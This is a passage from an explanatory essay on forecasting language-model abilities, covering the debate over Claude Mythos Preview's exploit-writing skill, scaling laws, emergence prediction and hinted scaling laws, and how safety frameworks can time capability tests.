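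Some accounts make a broader claim than Anthropic did. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for example, states that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's statement could be true even if training included exercises in repairing insecure code, as long as nobody designed them to teach attacks.

A 2026 blog post, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suggests instead that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on security tasks. Such tasks suit the method because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. The post also points to the uneven gains, which were very large in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. It argues that a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill.

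The author calls this highly speculative and has no inside information. The uneven gains also fit Anthropic's account, since better coding could help most on security tasks that earlier models had narrowly failed. Anthropic's direct statement is stronger evidence than an inference from test scores, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the training tasks. Anthropic also says that it traced the model's unusually fast general progress to human research and that it gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. That disclosure was about whether AI had sped up the company's research, not whether the model had trained on security exercises.

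Outsiders could test the claim if Anthropic let them inspect the list of reinforcement-learning tasks and run saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Kou and colleagues used such copies to find when "wait" entered OLMo-3. A stronger test would be to remove security material from the data and retrain the model, as researchers have done with translations in small models, but this would be extremely expensive at this scale.

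Developers may also foresee an ability they did not target. Anthropic had been testing its models' security skills before Mythos Preview, and a month before the announcement it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. It therefore knew to watch exploit writing, though it may not have predicted how fast the skill would improve. DeepSeek's researchers hoped that reinforcement learning would produce new ways of reasoning, though they were still struck by the "aha moment". Both developers had reason to look for the ability, as Google's researchers had with object detectors in 2012.

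The April 2026 statement also covers only one model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better on security tests. Once a developer knows its models can write exploits, it may train later models to write them for defensive work, or to refuse.

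## Attempts to forecast abilities before a model is trained

To forecast what a large model will be able to do, a developer can train smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from their results. A full forecast has four links:

1. from training compute to the model's loss on ordinary text
2. from that loss to the probability the model gives to the right answer to a test question
3. from those probabilities to a score on the whole test
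4. from the score to how well the model does a job in real use

The first link is the most dependable, and errors build up along the chain.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early forecast. The company fitted this curve to smaller models:

*L* = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models, which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve, *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, is the power law between loss *L* and training compute *C* described earlier, with a negative exponent *b* and an added constant *c* for the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results. The forecast closely matched the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not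 in the training data.

OpenAI also forecast part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, the company found that

−(average of ln(pass rate)) ≈ *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

Suppose a small model solves each problem in 5% of its attempts. The negative natural logarithm of this pass rate is 3.0. If every tenfold increase in compute halves that value, three such increases lower it to 1.5, 0.75 and then 0.375, which correspond to pass rates of 22%, 47% and 69%.

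The method can use very low pass rates, but not zero. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI calls the prediction for the third-easiest group very accurate and most of the others almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The company published the curve for only one group, so outsiders can't check the rest.

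The same report includes a test on which extrapolation would have failed. The task, called Hindsight Neglect, is to decide whether someone was right to take a bet. If a player takes a bet with a 10% chance of winning $5 and a 90% chance of losing $50, and happens to win, the right answer is still that taking it was a mistake, because the average result is a loss of $44.50. But in the worked examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that these examples are correct but misleading, since a model could get them all right from the outcome alone.

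Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extending the earlier scores would have forecast a further decline. Smaller models' scores were an equally poor guide to performance on Word in Context, where GPT-3 failed and a larger model of the same general kind succeeded.

### From compute to loss

Even forecasts of loss vary a good deal in quality. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several on Delphi, an open family of language models trained with one recipe at many sizes. The forecasters could use 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the loss of seven larger runs, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute.

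| Forecast | Average error in the loss |
|---|---|
| Standard scaling law with parameters and data | 0.149 |
| Delphi team's own forecast | 0.018 |
| Standard law, corrected by a machine-learning model that uses each run's settings | 0.009 |

An error of 0.149 is large, because under the Chinchilla scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 0.13.

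One source of error is that very different curves can fit the results from the same small models. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an artificial example of two curves whose fitting errors are both within 1% of the best possible. When the curves are extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6.

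They also examined four real families of models. Curves that fitted at least as well as the one the usual method found differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied. Part of this spread arose because the usual method failed to find the best fit, which a more thorough search can correct. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, curves that differ hugely in compute may differ only slightly in loss. The difference in compute still matters to a developer who wants to know how large a model must be to cross a threshold.

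Poorly tuned small models cause errors too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With four combinations they could see no scaling law, with 64 they found an imprecise one, and with 256 they found an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. The researchers still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

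### How wrong options spoil a forecast

The next two links are hard to forecast even on seemingly simple multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced how a model's probabilities are turned into its score. A language model assigns probability to every possible continuation, including many that are not among the options. The tester keeps only the options' probabilities, rescales them to add up to 100%, and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest.

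In this invented example, the larger model gives the right option twice as much probability as the smaller one but gets the question wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 4% | 8% |
| Most tempting wrong option | 1% | 10% |
| Each of the other two wrong options | 1% | 1% |
| Right option after rescaling | 57% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions tracked training compute, using five model families and 12 tests. On a set of hard school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probability over the answer options reduced that share to 40%. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The patterns were similar on the other tests.

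Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Suppose two models each give the right option a 40% probability on every question. A model that gives 20% to each of the three wrong options scores 100%, while one that always puts the remaining 60% on a single wrong option scores zero.

The Brier score is continuous, but it did not restore the lost correlation. This qualifies the 2023 advice of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo to use continuous measures for forecasting. A measure also has to be predictable, and the Brier score depends on the wrong options as much as accuracy does.

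A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. That might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But even in cases where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests, so forecasts for written answers must fail for other reasons.

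### How often test scores follow the loss

Some forecasters skip the individual probabilities and fit a curve directly from loss to test score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had proposed such a curve. Scores on 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or rose in a steep S-shape that is hard to extrapolate.

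The text used to measure loss can also change the result. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On a reading comprehension test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

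The 39% is not a general success rate, because the same task can behave differently in two studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On one task, scores changed direction in the first group's results but followed a clean curve in the second's. On another, the second group's models showed no trend only because their losses were too close together to reveal one.

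Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers keep the training recipe fixed. In their work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if their pre-training data is the same. That evidence is compatible with the irregular curves, because two models with the same loss can have the same score even if nobody could have predicted it.

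### Forecasts from public models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* overcomes the shortage of model sizes by combining results from 77 public models in 21 families. Some families gain more ability than others from the same amount of compute, so the researchers described each model by its scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

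These scores rise and fall together. A single number per model, close to an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three numbers captured about 97%. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's three numbers, its predicted score on a new task is usually

score ≈ 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)))

The researchers fitted the weights *w* on weaker models and tested the formula on stronger ones, using 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing in the standard split. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the formula predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. It also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help on maths word problems.

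The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for a model with 405 billion parameters. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the newer ones.

The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. But that prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which exist only after training. To forecast an untrained model, a developer would first have to estimate those scores from its compute, which would reintroduce the errors of the earlier links.

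*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the main number extracted from the tests mostly reflects model size, and that the set of numbers fits the original tests too closely. An alternative method that separates size from ability was more accurate at predicting scores on new tasks.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

If all of a developer's models score at chance on a task, there is no trend from which to predict how a stronger model will score. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) produced a trend by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Scores still stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began in weaker models than it had without fine-tuning. With more examples, it began in even weaker models.

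They described the score with a line that is flat until the loss falls to a threshold *E*:

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

*B* is the score at chance and *A* is the steepness of the rise. The threshold depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

*E* = *k* × (ln *D*)^*α* + *c*

The forecaster fits this formula to fine-tuned models and then sets *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.10 with 1,000 examples and 1.98 with 100. If *α* is 1, the formula gives 1.82 for five examples. The forecaster would then predict that models will start to do the task from a prompt once their loss falls below 1.82.

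Snell and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions, using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model for the forecast and larger models to check it. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the correct loss. An error of 0.1 can still be serious, since it doubled the required model size in the earlier example based on Du and colleagues' formula.

The researchers then removed the best of the small models to see how early they could forecast successfully. They could forecast across a 4.3-fold increase in compute on MMLU and a 3.9-fold increase on the maths problems of GSM8K, but only 2.3-fold on a grammar test and 1.9-fold on everyday reasoning. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 had covered a 1,000-fold increase, but only for programming problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

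Snell and colleagues also forecast when LLaMA 2 models would begin to improve on APPS, a hard programming test. The largest model in the family, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They estimated that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but nobody has checked this forecast. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would have brought anyway, or it may bring out an ability that the model already has.

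### Hinted scaling laws

Another way to get information from models that score near zero is to give them hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of hint to measure how scores change with both model size and the amount of help, then calculated what a larger model would score without any.

Truncation gives the model the beginning of a correct solution. Suppose the problem is to count the eggs in four boxes of six plus five loose ones. The solution begins "Four boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs". At a hint level *H* of 0.5, the model gets the first half of the solution's words. At *H* = 1, it gets the whole solution except the final answer.

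Masking hides random words throughout the solution. At *H* = 0.5, the same sentence might read "Four ___ hold 4 ___ 6 ___ 24 ___".

Logit mixing uses a second, stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives each candidate a number called a logit, and higher logits become higher probabilities. The program adds the teacher's logits to the model's:

mixed logit = model's logit + *H* × teacher's logit

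Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. The model gives the correct one a logit of 0 and the wrong one a logit of 1, while the teacher gives them 4 and 0. The correct token's probability is 27% without a hint, 73% at *H* = 0.5 and 95% at *H* = 1.

#### The fitted curve

With all three kinds of hint, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore put both into one formula:

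accuracy = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) × *σ*(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))

Here *σ*(*z*) is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). *C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. *F* is a floor, the score of models too weak to do the task, and *A* and *B* are the upper and lower limits of the curve. The three *β* values set how much compute and hints contribute.

As an example, take *β*₁ = 2, *β*₂ = 4 and *β*₃ = −46, with limits of 0 and 1 and no floor:

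| Training FLOPs | No hint | *H* = 1 | *H* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 2% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 98% | Over 99% |

Both small models would look incapable of the task without hints, and a forecaster could infer almost nothing about the largest model from their scores. When the small models get hints, the forecaster can use their scores to work out how fast accuracy rises with compute and that one unit of hint is worth a hundredfold increase in compute. The forecaster can then set *H* to zero and calculate the 50% for the largest model.

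#### The errors

The most detailed test used the Delphi models on GSM8K. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the solution in its prompt. The table gives each forecast's error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Standard law | Hinted law |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi model of 10²³ FLOPs, from models of at most 10²⁰ | 13 | Under 3 |
| Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion parameters on AIME, from the two smallest models | 88.2 | 3.0 |
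| Median over all families and tests | 21 | 4.3 |

The Delphi model scored 25.9%. The standard law, an S-shaped curve through the scores without hints, was still 12 points too low when the researchers included models of up to 10²² FLOPs. It predicted almost 100% for the Qwen2.5 model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast in that row averages the truncation and masking forecasts, which need no teacher. This average beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons.

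Chance differences between training runs greatly affected the accuracy of forecasts. On Delphi, the logit-mixing forecasts had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several random seeds for most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used one seed per size.

The researchers also tried a two-step forecast, predicting each model's loss on the worked solutions from its compute, then its accuracy from that loss. When based only on the small Delphi models, this forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Results from stronger outside models helped determine the curve relating loss to accuracy, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in accuracy because the largest Delphi model lies close to the steepest part of that curve.

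A useful hint has to help a model more the closer the model is to solving the problem. As a control, the researchers considered giving the correct answer outright with probability *H*. This makes the test easier, but a model that scores zero without help then scores exactly *H*, whatever its size, so its results add no information.

#### Where the method could fail

These forecasts were for models that already existed. The largest Delphi model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Delphi is also the only family that its developers built to study scale, and the researchers had a single run at its largest size. The main comparisons leave out families in which all the models, or none, scored zero without hints, and standard laws are weakest in the cases that remain.

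The method needs a correct solution to every problem. For AIME and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers got solutions from much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A developer forecasting the abilities of its own most capable model may have no stronger model to use, in which case people would have to supply the solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect tests with verified, readable solutions to become harder to build as models improve.

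### Training, prompts and tools that come later

A forecast based on pre-training can miss the effects of later training. In 2023 this seemed a minor problem for some tests, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training. In 2025, however, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 about fivefold without further pre-training, a rise that a law relating AIME scores to pre-training compute would not have predicted.

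*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the highest scores that models reach at a given level of pre-training compute, whatever their post-training. These limits have stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where they keep rising. A forecaster could therefore use them to allow for typical post-training on many tests, but would probably underestimate mathematics scores.

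Developers also change the pre-training data. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's data. This may explain some of the difference between GPT-4's score of 92% on the test and GPT-3.5's 57%, which would then not be due to scale alone. A scaling law fitted to models trained without such data would not account for its effect.

Prompting methods and tools also make forecasts less certain. Forecasters could predict the gain from chain-of-thought prompting because they already had results for it in weaker models, but they can't do this for a method that nobody has invented yet. A model that can run its own programs may also find and fix mistakes that would count against it in a test with a single attempt.

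### From a test score to real use

The last link, from a benchmark score to the ability it is meant to measure, has the least evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular set of problems. A score can be too high because the questions were in the training data, or wrong because the answer key has errors. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can also change a model's results considerably.

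Test scores can also hide the small differences in reliability that, as Barak argued, determine whether a model completes a long task. According to a calculation in the newsletter Interconnects, raising the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the overall success rate over 1,000 steps from 36.8% to 90%. Models with those two per-step rates would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of single steps.

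### Abilities without a test, and testing during training

Every method here starts with a specific task. OpenAI needed programming problems, Snell and colleagues needed examples for fine-tuning, and van Adrichem and colleagues needed worked solutions. None of the methods can identify abilities that nobody has thought to test, which was one of Ganguli and colleagues' worries in 2022. Anthropic could at least measure exploit writing in Mythos Preview, because it already had security tests. A developer might learn from a forecast of general ability that a new model will be much stronger overall, but not which new skills it will have.

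A developer's safety framework sets out when to test for dangerous abilities and how to respond. It can allow for bad forecasts by requiring tests at intervals during training. Snell and colleagues' results suggest how close together these tests should be. If developers can predict a threshold only when it is two to four times the current compute away, tests at every tenfold increase in compute could skip the range where prediction is possible. Developers can test more often by using copies of the model saved during a single training run.

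The framework can also leave a margin for forecast error. The largest error in the logit-mixing forecasts for Delphi was 6.6 points. A developer that wanted safeguards in place before a model reached a 20% success rate on a dangerous task would therefore have to act when the forecast reached about 13%. A wider margin would be sensible for a new task or a larger jump in compute, since the 6.6-point figure comes from one family of models and one maths test.

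Frequent testing is expensive for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. Hints might reduce the number of attempts needed. On AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked seven very weak models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts. The researchers suggest that a hint for a longer task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it, but they have not tried this on safety tests.
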